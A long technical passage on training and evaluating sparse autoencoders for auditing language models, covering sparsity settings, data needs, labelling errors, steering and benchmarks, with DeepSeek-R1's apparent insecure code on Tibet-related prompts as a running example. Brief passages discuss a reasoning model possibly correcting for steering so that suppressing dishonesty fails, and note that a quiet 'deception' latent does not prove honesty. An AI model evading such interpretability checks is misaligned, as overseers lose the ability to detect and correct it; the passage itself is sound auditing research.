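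Measured results give little reason to prefer one gate over another. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) compared TopK and BatchTopK at 32 active latents per token on Llama 3.1 8B, and both explained 68% of the variance. JumpReLU explained 76%, but with about 100 active latents, so the result is little evidence that its gate is better. Goodfire did not use TopK or JumpReLU for its first release because they seemed to produce some latents that fire on a very large share of tokens. For an outsider who can do only a few training runs, BatchTopK is a sensible first choice because it reaches the chosen L0 without tuning, which makes the choice of L0 more important.

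### What a wrong L0 does

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, and that setting it too high or too low damages the latents themselves. Researchers used to treat the choice as a matter of preference. A lower L0 gives fewer latents to read per token and a higher one gives a better reconstruction, and published comparisons plot reconstruction quality against L0.

In one experiment, SAEs were trained on artificial data whose true features were known. The data had five features in a 20-dimensional space, each active 40% of the time, so two were active on average. The fifth feature tended to appear together with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions exactly. A second SAE started with the correct directions and an L0 of 1.8, but training moved it away from them, and the latents for the other four features each absorbed some of the fifth.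 When the correlation was reversed, so that the fifth feature tended to be absent when the others were present, the four latents absorbed a negative amount of it. In a real model, the same effect would give a latent for French poetry a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

This happens because blending lowers the loss. If two features often occur together and the SAE has room for only one latent, a latent that points partly towards both leaves less error than one that points towards a single feature. On a larger artificial set with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE limited to 5 active latents had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would mean rejecting the correct one.

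An L0 that is too high does less harm than one that is too low. At 18, the SAE still had many correct latents, whereas at 5 every latent was affected. SAEs whose L0 started high and fell to 11 during training also learned the right features, but those whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 never fully recovered. Koriagin and colleagues also start high, lowering the number of active latents from 128 to 32 over the first tenth of training.

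Blending could be especially misleading in an investigation like the one into DeepSeek-R1's code. Suppose an outsider records R1 mostly on programming tasks that mention Tibet, so that Tibet and careless code appear together far more often than in ordinary text. If L0 is too low, the SAE could merge the two into one latent. That latent would look like proof that R1 links them, even though the link came from the outsider's choice of text.

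Nobody knows the true L0 of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect test. Latents that have absorbed pieces of the same features point in more similar directions, so they take the average overlap between all pairs of decoder directions:

c_dec = average of |cos(direction i, direction j)| over all pairs of latents

The overlap was lowest at the true L0 in the artificial data. The next test used SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained at many values of L0 on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. As L0 fell, the overlap began to rise sharply at around 200. The SAEs near that point also did best on more than 100 classification tasks in which a probe could use only a few latents.

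The curve is sometimes nearly flat over a wide range above that point, and its lowest point isn't always where the latents work best. The researchers recommend using the curve mainly to rule out values that are clearly too low. There may not be one right L0 for a whole SAE. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

By this test, most published SAEs have too low an L0. Values under 100 are common on Neuronpedia, and Goodfire's two Llama SAEs have L0s of 91 and 121. However, *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that SAEs with fewer latents and a lower L0 than usual were better for steering. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead suspect that a low L0 explains why steering with SAEs so often disappoints. Neither claim has much evidence, since Goodfire published no comparison and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test steering. For finding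 features, an auditor's first concern, the probing results support a higher L0 than most people use. An outsider could train SAEs at L0s of 50, 100, 200 and 400 and compare the overlaps. All four runs can use the same stored activations, so the model has to run only once.

### How wide to make the dictionary

A wider dictionary reconstructs the activations better. In Koriagin and colleagues' largest runs, each doubling of the number of latents added two to three percentage points of explained variance. A dictionary that is too narrow forces several features to share a latent, which causes the same blending as a low L0. One that is too wide splits features into finer variants, which leaves more latents to label.

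The right width also depends on the use. Goodfire found that steering worked better with narrower SAEs near the middle of the model, and expected classification to work better with wider ones near the beginning or end. It suggested Matryoshka training as a possible way to serve both uses, since a Matryoshka SAE contains narrower SAEs. Developers with large budgets have trained much wider SAEs than outsiders have. OpenAI's *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4, more than 500 times as many as Goodfire used for R1. Outsiders are limited mostly by data, because a wider SAE needs more activations to train on.

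### How many different activations the SAE needs

An SAE can train on the same activation more than once, so the number of distinct activations and the total number of presentations are separate choices. The first determines how much an outsider has to record and store, and the second determines how long the SAE trains. Koriagin and colleagues varied the two separately in 96 training runs.

All the runs used the residual stream after layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, recorded on FineWeb, a large public collection of web text. The SAEs were BatchTopK with an L0 of 32. The researchers tried four dictionary sizes (16k, 32k, 64k and 128k latents) and three training lengths (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion activations, counting repeats). For each combination, they tried eight amounts of distinct data, from all fresh activations down to 1/128 of the total, replayed 128 times. They measured explained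 variance on a million tokens that no SAE had trained on.

With little distinct data the results were poor, and no amount of repetition made up for it. For the 16k dictionary at 128 million presentations, one million activations shown 128 times explained 58% of the variance, and 128 million shown once explained 64%. But the gain came early. After a certain amount of distinct data the curve went flat, and replaying old activations worked almost as well as adding new ones. The researchers counted an SAE as having reached this plateau when its explained variance was within half a percentage point of the best in its group. The smallest tested amounts that met this standard were:

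| Latents | 128M presentations | 640M presentations | 1.28B presentations | Storage for the last column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 8M | 20M | 20M | 153 GiB |
| 32k | 16M | 40M | 40M | 305 GiB |
| 64k | 16M | 80M | 80M | 610 GiB |
| 128k | 16M | 80M | 160M | 1.19 TiB |

At the largest total number of presentations, an SAE needs about 1,250 distinct activations per latent, so doubling the dictionary size doubles the data needed. For the three smaller dictionaries, training twice as long (1.28 billion presentations instead of 640 million) did not require more distinct activations. The numbers in the 128-million column are lower mainly because those SAEs had not finished learning.

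The savings in storage are large. Each activation of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, or 8 KiB. Storing a fresh one for every presentation would take:

1,280,000,000 × 8 KiB ≈ 9.54 TiB

The 16k dictionary needs 20 million recorded activations, or 153 GiB, which fits on a laptop's disk. The training program goes through them 64 times. The 128k dictionary needs 160 million activations, or 1.19 TiB, and the program goes through them eight times.

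Replay also reduces the time spent running the model. If recording an activation takes ten times as long as one training step on it, the 16k example takes about a tenth as long with replay as with fresh activations. The researchers gave the formula for this estimate but did not time a complete run.

#### The fitted law

Koriagin and colleagues also fitted a formula to the 96 results, so that others could estimate the plateau without repeating the experiment. It converts replayed data into an equivalent amount of fresh data:

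N_eff = U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

Here U is the number of distinct activations and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R\* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. While R is much smaller than R\*, a repeat is nearly as good as a new activation. When it is much larger, further repeats add almost nothing. Explained variance then follows from the dictionary size D and the effective data:

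explained variance = 0.760 − 0.328 × D^(−0.486) − 0.440 × N_eff^(−0.477)

R\* = 103.3 × D^(−0.526)

The constants match the measured values if D is in thousands of latents and N_eff is in millions of activations. The second term is the loss from a limited dictionary, and the third is the loss from limited data.

For the 16k dictionary, R\* is about 24. Showing 20 million activations 64 times gives R = 63, so N_eff ≈ 20 × [1 + 24 × (1 − e^(−63/24))] ≈ 465 million. The formula predicts an explained variance of 0.651 with replay and 0.660 with 1.28 billion fresh activations. The difference of 0.009 is outside the tolerance, so the formula gives the next size up, 40 million, although 20 million was enough in the experiment. It overestimated the number needed in half of the twelve combinations and agreed with the measurements in the rest. For the 128k dictionary, R\* is only about 8, so repeats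 lose their value roughly three times as fast.

#### How far to trust it

The steep rise followed by a plateau also appeared at layers 5 and 25 of the same model, in three sizes of Qwen3, and with TopK and JumpReLU gates. The recommended numbers of activations are less certain, because the full grid covers one layer of one model at one sparsity, with a single training run per setting. With a tolerance of only half a point, random variation between runs might move a recommendation to the next size in the table. Halving the tolerance doubled the recommended amount for most dictionary sizes. A 32k dictionary needed 80 million activations for mathematical text, compared with 40 million for web text or Python code.

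The fixed L0 of 32 is a bigger concern because it is far below the roughly 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found for even smaller models. An SAE with a more suitable L0 might need a different amount of data.

Explained variance is also a poor measure of how well rare features are captured, and auditors often want those features. If a feature appears on one token in ten million, independently of the others, the chance that a buffer of U activations misses it is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^U. For 20 million activations that is about 13.5%, and a buffer that does contain the feature will have only about two examples. Missing it would hardly change the explained variance. The researchers' other tests are somewhat reassuring for ordinary features, since machine-written descriptions of the latents stayed accurate on small buffers and probing results barely changed. One score, which measures how often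 a specific latent fires in place of a more general one, got worse with more distinct data at two of the three dictionary sizes.

Someone studying a known problem can get around this by choosing what goes into the buffer. If they add 60 million tokens of R1's own programs to 3 billion tokens of other text and then sample 40 million tokens at random, the sample will contain about 800,000 tokens of the programs, or 400 programs of 2,000 tokens each. Keeping all of the programs and sampling only the other text would be better.

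How the law extends to very large models is unknown. Goodfire argues that these models need richer data because they represent more concepts and finer distinctions. This can be consistent with Koriagin and colleagues, whose data requirement grows with the dictionary, because a model with more concepts also needs a wider dictionary. At 1,250 activations per latent, the 3 billion activations that Goodfire recorded from Kimi K2 Thinking would be enough to train a dictionary of about 2.4 million latents. The R1 SAE, with 28,672 latents, would need only about 36 million activations, or half a terabyte at R1's larger vector size.

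### SAEs that outsiders have trained

Goodfire's R1 release contains a general reasoning SAE and a mathematics SAE, and its file name indicates layer 37. The settings file for the mathematics SAE gives a k of 128, so that SAE keeps at most 128 of its 28,672 latents on each token. Its dictionary has four latents for each of the 7,168 numbers in the activation vector, which is coarse for a model this large.

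Goodfire's general SAE for R1 had latents for behaviour typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking, where the model drops one approach and tries another. Steering with some latents worked only within a range of strengths. Above that range, R1 returned to its original behaviour, and its output became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Goodfire tentatively suggests that reasoning models can detect and correct for disturbances to their activations. An auditor who tested a latent only at a high strength could wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

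Few outsiders can run R1 to find out which texts activate a latent, so Goodfire also published databases of the strongest examples. According to the model card, Goodfire first uploaded the wrong version of its general SAE and replaced the file on 17 April. Anyone who downloaded it before then would have been interpreting the wrong dictionary. Before using any SAE, it is worth reconstructing a few hundred activations and checking that the error is reasonable.

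For Llama 3.3 70B, Goodfire trained on the activations after layer 50 of 80, using only conversations from the LMSYS-Chat-1M dataset. It had earlier trained on web text for the smaller Llama 3 8B, but those latents worked less well in chat. Goodfire suspected that many useful features sit on the markers that open and close each turn. The 70B SAE still covered biomedicine, physics, programming and the sounds of words. Goodfire evaluated it by steering the model towards behaviours such as talking like a pirate and having Claude score the results. The scores were not fully reliable. At one steering strength, every factual claim about the Andromeda galaxy was wrong, but the score stayed high.

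Goodfire also removed features that it judged harmful, mostly graphic descriptions of crime. These features and dead latents together made up about 3.5% of the 70B SAE and 30% of the 8B one. Removing harmful features seems reasonable for a public product, but an auditor may need them. Goodfire invited safety researchers to request these features. It has since closed its service for using the SAEs, but the two SAEs it published for download work without the service.

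Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* dates the OpenMOSS team's SAEs for the distilled R1 to February 2025 and lists them with 32k latents. OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill*, which holds 103 gigabytes of files, includes three versions: one trained on 800 million tokens of general text from SlimPajama, one on 800 million tokens of mathematical reasoning, and one on 400 million tokens of each. Other researchers can compare the three to see how much the choice of text changes the latents, without training their own SAEs. The team's earlier *Llama Scope* consists of 256 SAEs covering every layer and sublayer of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

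### Dead latents

Some latents stop firing early in training and never recover. These dead latents never pass the gate, so they contribute nothing to the reconstruction and get no gradient from its loss. They are easy to detect by counting how often each latent fires over, say, the last ten million tokens. Dead latents waste part of the dictionary, and a large number suggests that the SAE is too wide for its data or that the learning rate is wrong.

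The standard remedy for dead latents is an extra term in the loss. In its most common form, this term trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones, so they receive gradients again. Koriagin and colleagues gave this term 1/32 the weight of the main loss.

When Goodfire mixed web text and other instructions with its chat data, the SAE learned more varied features but had far more dead and nearly dead latents. Goodfire attributes this to each feature appearing less often, so that a latent goes longer between examples. If so, replaying a buffer of varied activations several times might help, though Goodfire did not test that.

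### Massive activations

On a few tokens, a model's activations can be hundreds of times larger than usual in one or two dimensions. These large activations are connected to the attention sinks that Goodfire found in R1. They can cause most of the variation in a set of activations to lie along a single direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

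This ruins explained variance as a measure of quality. An SAE that gets the one dominant direction right will score near 100% whatever it does with the rest, and the rest contains nearly everything an auditor cares about. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance and still missed 33% of what lay outside that direction. If w is the share of the dominant direction, then:

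(unexplained share outside the direction) ÷ (reported unexplained share) ≈ 1/(1 − w)

With w = 0.97, as in the small older model GPT-2, the real error is about 33 times what the usual score suggests.

The dominant direction also makes rankings of latents by importance unreliable. Researchers often rank latents by removing each one and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the same data from several random starting points and checked whether the top 50 latents reappeared. In GPT-2, only 3 of the 50 did, compared with about half of all latents.

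Their explanation is that TopK limits the number of active latents but not their strength, so there are endlessly many ways to build one huge direction out of several latents that point only partly along it, with the parts pointing elsewhere cancelling out. Removing any one of these latents breaks the cancellation and does a lot of damage, which makes the latent look important. To test this, they added a small L1 penalty, which penalizes these combinations more than a single well-aligned latent. The share of the top 50 that reappeared rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty never had the problem, which is a point in favour of the older ReLU gate.

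Delisle and Tan's own remedy is to take the direction out before training. If v is the dominant direction and x an activation with the average already subtracted, the SAE trains on:

x − (v · x) v

The user adds the missing part back to the SAE's reconstruction before passing it to the model. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 then reappeared. The error outside the dominant direction fell by a third in Qwen2.5-7B and by less than 5% in the others. For an existing SAE, excluding latents that point noticeably along v from the ranking worked nearly as well.

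The simpler precautions help in some models but not others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the very large activations occur almost entirely on the first token, and excluding that token cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same step left the share at 99.7%. Scaling every vector to the same length, as Koriagin and colleagues did, should also help, because very large vectors then count no more than others. Qwen-Scope discarded extreme activations before training. When Delisle and Tan scored its SAEs on unfiltered activations, the error outside the dominant direction was typically about 99 times the reported error. When they dropped the most extreme 0.8% of activations, the two errors were nearly equal. An SAE's score can therefore depend heavily on which tokens the evaluator includes.

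These experiments used small SAEs and only 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, but the check takes minutes and does not depend on their results. An outsider can compute w on the recorded activations and, if w is large, report explained variance with and without that direction.

Even with the direction removed, only 44% to 68% of all latents reappeared in a second run, so a single SAE is one of many possible dictionaries for the same activations. Training a second SAE from a different starting point on the same stored data takes little compute, and a latent that appears in both is better evidence than a latent found in only one.

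### The error that remains

No SAE reconstructs activations completely. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, SAEs with 64 active latents left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The constant of 0.760 in Koriagin and colleagues' law implies that at an L0 of 32, even an unlimited dictionary with unlimited data would miss about a quarter of the variance at that layer. A higher L0 recovers some of that variance, but Goodfire notes early evidence that scale alone will not remove the error.

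One possible reason is that some concepts are not straight directions, so representing them takes a sum of many directions. Another is interference between features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model has to fit three features into two numbers. The first feature has its own position, and the other two share the second position with opposite signs. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2). The SAE recovers strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature looks weaker than the first and the third looks absent.

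They prove that under their assumptions an SAE recovers every feature only if the features are so sparse that two are almost never active at once. Their mathematical model leaves out the offsets and uses the same table for encoding and decoding. Its features overlap far more than most would in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the loss in a real model should be less drastic. But two features that a model rarely uses together could well share a direction in this way, and an auditor who studies text where both occur would see neither correctly.

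The part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct could contain the signal behind the behaviour an auditor wants to explain. When Goodfire steers with an SAE, it computes the reconstruction error x − x̂, changes the chosen latent, and adds the error back. This keeps the model working normally, but it leaves anything in the error unchanged. An auditor might suppress every latent related to Tibet and see no change in R1's code, because the dictionary never captured the relevant signal.

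Researchers measure how much the reconstruction error matters by replacing x with x̂ while the model runs. Goodfire compares the resulting increase in prediction error with the increase from deleting the activation. If prediction error is normally 2.0, but 2.3 with x̂ and 8.0 with the activation deleted, the ratio is 0.3/6.0, or 5%. This ratio is an average over ordinary text, so it can be low even if the SAE has lost a rare behaviour entirely.

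For R1, a more direct test would repeat CrowdStrike's experiment with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation. If programs written under the Tibet instruction were still vulnerable more often than the others, the SAE would have kept enough of the signal to be worth searching. If the difference vanished while R1 otherwise wrote code as well as before, the cause would probably lie in the reconstruction error, where labelling the SAE's features would not find it. The test would need more than 250 programs per instruction, since the original gap of eight percentage points was only about twice what chance would typically produce.

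## Labelling features and checking the labels

Training an SAE does not produce labels for its latents. For example, latent 9463 in OpenMOSS's SAE for layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B responds to coffee, but someone has to look at the tokens that activate it to find that out. Labelling all 32,768 latents by hand would take about 2,700 hours at five minutes each, so researchers give the job to a language model. Most of the labels on Neuronpedia come from this process.

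### From activating texts to a label

Automated labelling has three steps:

1. Run text through the model and the SAE, and note where each latent is active and how strongly. This is when the positions saved during recording become essential, because every latent value has to lead back to a word.
2. Show a language model some of the texts that activate one latent, and ask it to describe what they have in common.
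3. Give the description to a language model that has not seen those examples, and test how well it can predict from the description alone whether the latent is active on new text.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical method for labelling latents and checking the labels. It skips latents that are active on fewer than one token in a million. For each remaining latent, GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 of the most strongly activating sequences and writes a short description. A second instance of GPT-4o-mini then gets that description and 100 test sequences, 50 that activate the latent at various strengths and 50 random ones that do not. The label's score is the share of sequences the second instance sorts correctly, so guessing would give 0.5. For the paper's ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, 200 randomly chosen latents averaged 0.90.

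An older method asks the language model to predict how active the latent is at each token, and uses the correlation with the true values as the score. Goodfire made two other changes for its Llama 3 8B SAE. It showed Claude examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because a latent can respond to one thing when strongly active and to something broader when weakly active. It also added a harder test, in which a language model gets one label and four texts and must pick the text that activates the latent. The other three are distractors chosen using the ten labels closest in meaning, since a label can separate coffee from random text and still fail to separate it from tea. Random guessing would score 25%.

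All of these scores measure how well a label describes the text that activates a latent, not what the latent does to the model's output. Goodfire found its labels were often poor for the most influential latents, because many of these are active on punctuation or on the special markers that divide a conversation. Claude tended to describe the marker and miss the information that the latent stored there about the preceding text. If a latent that leads DeepSeek-R1 to write careless code were active at the end of its reasoning, it might be labelled "end of reasoning section", and an auditor searching the labels for "security" would miss it. Goodfire reports that having the language model revise its labels over several rounds improved them substantially.

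### A label that scores well and is wrong

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to repeat the main results of Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* on an open model. They used OpenMOSS's SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Latent 30028 in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee", but it responds to the token "coff", so it was active on "coffin" as well as on "coffee" and "coffee shop".

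In ordinary text, "coff" nearly always begins the word "coffee", so almost every example the labelling model reads will be about coffee. If 48 of the 50 activating test sequences mention coffee and two mention coffins, and the second language model gets only the two coffin sequences wrong, the label "references to coffee" scores 0.98. The harder test would probably not help either, since the closest labels concern tea or cafés.

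To catch such an error, someone has to write texts for which two explanations predict different activations. A true coffee latent should be active on "espresso" and inactive on "coffin", while a latent for "coff" should do the opposite. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) automates part of this by having a language model list words related to a concept, keep those with more than one meaning, and write passages that use the other meaning. This could have caught another of the bad labels, "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", because its latent is also strongly active when a photographer adjusts a camera's exposure. It would miss the coffin error, which depends on spelling.

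Ronge and colleagues found several other kinds of mismatch:

- A latent labelled as the word "Morocco" is also active on "morsel" and "morals".
- A latent for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" is active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" by itself.
- A latent whose label mentions climate change is active on 96.67% of all tokens.
- Layer 18 has five coffee latents with slightly different labels. The researchers wrote ten terms to fit each label, and for three of the five sets, a different latent responded more strongly than the one that the terms were meant for.

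They also reproduced the basic positive results. The coffee latent in layer 18 was active on English, German and Japanese text about coffee, and its activity rose steadily across four groups of sentences, ordered from unrelated to coffee to directly about it. A latent for regret and mourning and another for the phrase "would have" also matched their labels.

The researchers chose these cases by hand and say they could not test a representative sample, so the cases don't show what share of labels is wrong. They argue that if a small team can find such failures so easily, safety work needs better than this. Anthropic's researchers have themselves suggested treating automated labels only as hypotheses. It also matters whether the problem is in the latent or its label. The "coff" latent behaves consistently, and only its label is wrong. A latent for a piece of a word is unsurprising in layer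 29 of 32, where activations are close to a prediction of the next token. But the "Morocco" latent is in layer 18, where one would expect more abstract features.

### Testing a label by steering

Steering tests a label without depending on the choice of texts. If a latent stands for coffee, strengthening it should make the model write about coffee, and suppressing it should make the model stop. When Ronge and colleagues gave Llama the opening "My favorite drink is", it continued with margaritas and mojitos. With the layer 18 coffee latent at a steering strength of 2, it continued with coffee. Steering also showed that the label "references to coffee" was wrong, because the latent affected the word "coffin" too. The model normally used that word to continue a sentence about a funeral, but with the latent strongly suppressed it wrote words such as "casket" instead.

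The effect of steering does not always grow smoothly with strength. A tennis latent changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis at strength 2. A latent for the effects of coffee on health produced coffee at strength 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at strengths 6 and 8. A latent for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin. Each result is a single answer to a single prompt, and the program chose words partly at random, so any small disturbance might have turned baseball into soccer. A fairer test would use many prompts and compare the results with steering by a random direction of the same length.

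A latent's label may be right even if changing the latent fails to steer the model. On Llama 3 8B, Goodfire found that some latents steered reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Goodfire conjectures that the model builds some features up over several layers. An SAE at layer 19 would then capture only the part built so far, and later layers would add the rest after the change. Strengthening a single latent was usually enough to produce a behaviour, but suppressing a behaviour often required changing several latents at once, perhaps because later layers restored what Goodfire had removed.

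Goodfire also used a method of choosing which latents to steer that doesn't rely on labels. Take a token that the model wrote, and compute:

target = score of that token − average score of all possible tokens

An auditor can then calculate how much a small change in each latent, at each earlier token, would change the target, and add up the results for each latent over all those tokens. The latents with the largest totals are the best candidates. Subtracting the average keeps out latents that raise the score of every token. For one of R1's vulnerable programs, the auditor could start from the token where the code becomes unsafe. A badly labelled latent on a special marker would be as likely to appear as any other. But the calculation has to run backwards through the layers above the SAE, which takes far more memory than recording does. Goodfire described the method for an 8-billion-parameter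 model.

### Steering R1

Steering affects R1 only after its opening phrase, and steering too strongly returns it to its original behaviour. Goodfire demonstrates steering within these limits with two latents. A latent for division made R1 divide instead of multiply when asked "What is 1024 times 2?", and one labelled "Answer Quickly" shortened its thinking about the meaning of life. Each demonstration lets the reader try strengths up to 10 and marks the ones that work.

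In other models, stronger steering usually strengthens the same effect. As steering towards dogs increases, for example, a model writes about dogs more and more until its text makes no sense. Goodfire suggests that R1 detects and corrects such disturbances, based partly on how often reasoning models abandon a failing approach and try another. If Goodfire is right, an attempt to suppress dishonest answers in a reasoning model might fail because the model corrects for it.

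Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model, also reacted unevenly to stronger steering in the replication, but it moved to a third answer instead of returning to its original one. Whatever the explanation, a test on R1 has to start after the opening phrase and cover many strengths. Testing one latent at ten strengths with 250 programs each would take 2,500 programs, or about 5 million tokens if each program and its reasoning take 2,000. R1 would generate all of them at the slow decode speed.

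### AxBench and the reply to it

Steering also raises a practical question, which is whether an SAE gives better control over a model than simpler methods do. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labels from Neuronpedia's list for each of four SAEs in Google's Gemma Scope, covering two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma 2. For each label, a language model wrote 72 texts that contained the concept, and another 72 without it came from ordinary answers. The 144 examples cost less than a cent. The simplest competing method, difference in means, gets a steering direction d from them by subtraction:

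d = average activation on texts with the concept − average activation on texts without it

They then steered the model while it followed ordinary instructions, choosing the best steering strength on half of the instructions and testing it on the other half. A language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero.

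| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Telling the model in the prompt to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both detecting and steering | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| SAE latent | 0.165 |
| Direction from a probe | 0.098 |

Prompting is a demanding comparison because developers train chat models to follow instructions. It is also no substitute for learning what a latent does. The difference-in-means result is more damaging because that method needs only a handful of examples and no SAE, though it also scored low.

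The test also measures the accuracy of the SAE's labels together with how well its latents steer. The other methods learn each concept from the example texts, while the SAE has to use whichever latent carries that label. If the label is wrong, the judge scores the SAE on a concept that the latent never represented. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the SAE's weak results, and a separate test of concept detection supports this. The score in that test is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it. Latents chosen by their labels scored 0.695, and latents chosen because they best separated the example texts scored 0.917. But the latents chosen using the example texts steered no better than those chosen by label (0.157 against 0.165).

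Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, wrote a partial defence of SAEs. They replaced automated labelling with labels that people had already written, the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a latent was active, and counted the latent as predicting the tag if the share was above a threshold. They then compared the predictions with the real tags:

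F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

If there are 100 baseball posts and a latent picks out 80 of them along with 20 other posts, F1 is 160/(160 + 20 + 20) = 0.8. They adjusted the formula to make rare and common tags comparable, dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, and removed latents that seemed to have little effect on the output. Then they kept the 50 best matches from each forum and chose a separate steering strength for each match.

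In several settings, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. The gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed when the judge considered only whether the concept appeared. Removing the filter that selected latents for their effect on the output made little difference, so latents chosen only by what activates them could still steer the model.

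This shows that an SAE can contain latents that steer well, and that labelled text can be used to find them. It doesn't show that an SAE will have such a latent for a concept chosen in advance, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested the best 50 matches, while AxBench tested randomly sampled labels. The Stack Exchange tags may also be easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. The method takes under 24 hours on one H100 machine for most forums. Someone studying R1 could use it with programs labelled as vulnerable or safe in place of tagged posts, but they could also use those labels to train a plain probe, which doesn't need an SAE. The main reason to build an SAE is to find things that nobody thought to label, and that still depends on automated labelling.

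### Feature absorption

A label can also correctly describe everything that activates a latent and still mislead, because the latent doesn't activate on some inputs that fit the label. In *A is for Absorption* (2025), Chanin and colleagues describe a latent that was active on words beginning with S but not on "short". The SAE had a separate latent for "short", which had taken over the "begins with S" part of the activation. They call this feature absorption.

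It happens because the SAE can activate only a limited number of latents at once. Suppose the activation at "Tibet" contains one direction for "place in China" and another for Tibet itself. The SAE can represent them with two latents, or it can add the "place in China" direction to its Tibet latent and leave the general latent off. Training favors the second solution because it gives the same reconstruction and frees a latent for something else. The general latent then responds to Beijing, Shanghai and Sichuan but not to Tibet.

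An auditor who suppressed that general latent to test whether it caused R1's bad code would see no change at "Tibet" and might wrongly rule the concept out. The usual label score would not reveal this error, because the strongest examples would all be places in China and hardly any of the 50 random texts would mention Tibet. Similarly, an inactive "deception" latent does not prove that the model is being honest.

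One way to look for absorption is to train a probe for the general concept and list the tokens where the probe detects the concept but the latent does not activate. Matryoshka training should reduce absorption because it keeps some latents general.

### SAEBench, and scores that random SAEs can match

The most widely used set of tests for SAEs is SAEBench, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025. It includes a version of the label score described above and a measure of absorption, along with reconstruction quality. Two of its other tests measure whether single latents match single concepts:

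- Sparse probing takes a concept such as a text's sentiment or its programming language. It selects the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, and trains a classifier on that latent alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5.
- RAVEL tests editing. Given "Paris is in France", it replaces some of the latent values at "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still have its people speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

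Since nobody has a list of the features a language model really uses, none of these tests can check a latent against the truth. Korznikov and colleagues therefore asked whether an SAE that cannot learn properly would also score well. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens of web text, and compared them with three restricted versions. One had random decoder directions that could not change. Another had decoder directions that could move only slightly from their random starting points, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The third had a random encoder, so chance largely determined which texts activated each latent. The results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs, were:

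| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The label scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose decoder stayed near random. The researchers conclude that good scores on these tests are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

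They say that trained SAEs are "matched" by their baselines, but in their tables no single baseline equals the trained SAE on every test. Across several layers and two models, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. In the other layers they tested, RAVEL scores were between about 0.48 and 0.53 for every SAE. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, so a tie there gives little information about any of them.

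The near-random decoder can also move far from its random starting point. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start, which the limit allows, can have a component of 0.6 in any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions overlap by only about 0.02, so a latent could move a long way towards a real feature and stay within the limit. With a stricter limit of 0.95, probing fell to 0.64 and editing to 0.68. In both decoder baselines, the encoder still learned normally, and it determines which texts activate a latent, which is what a label describes.

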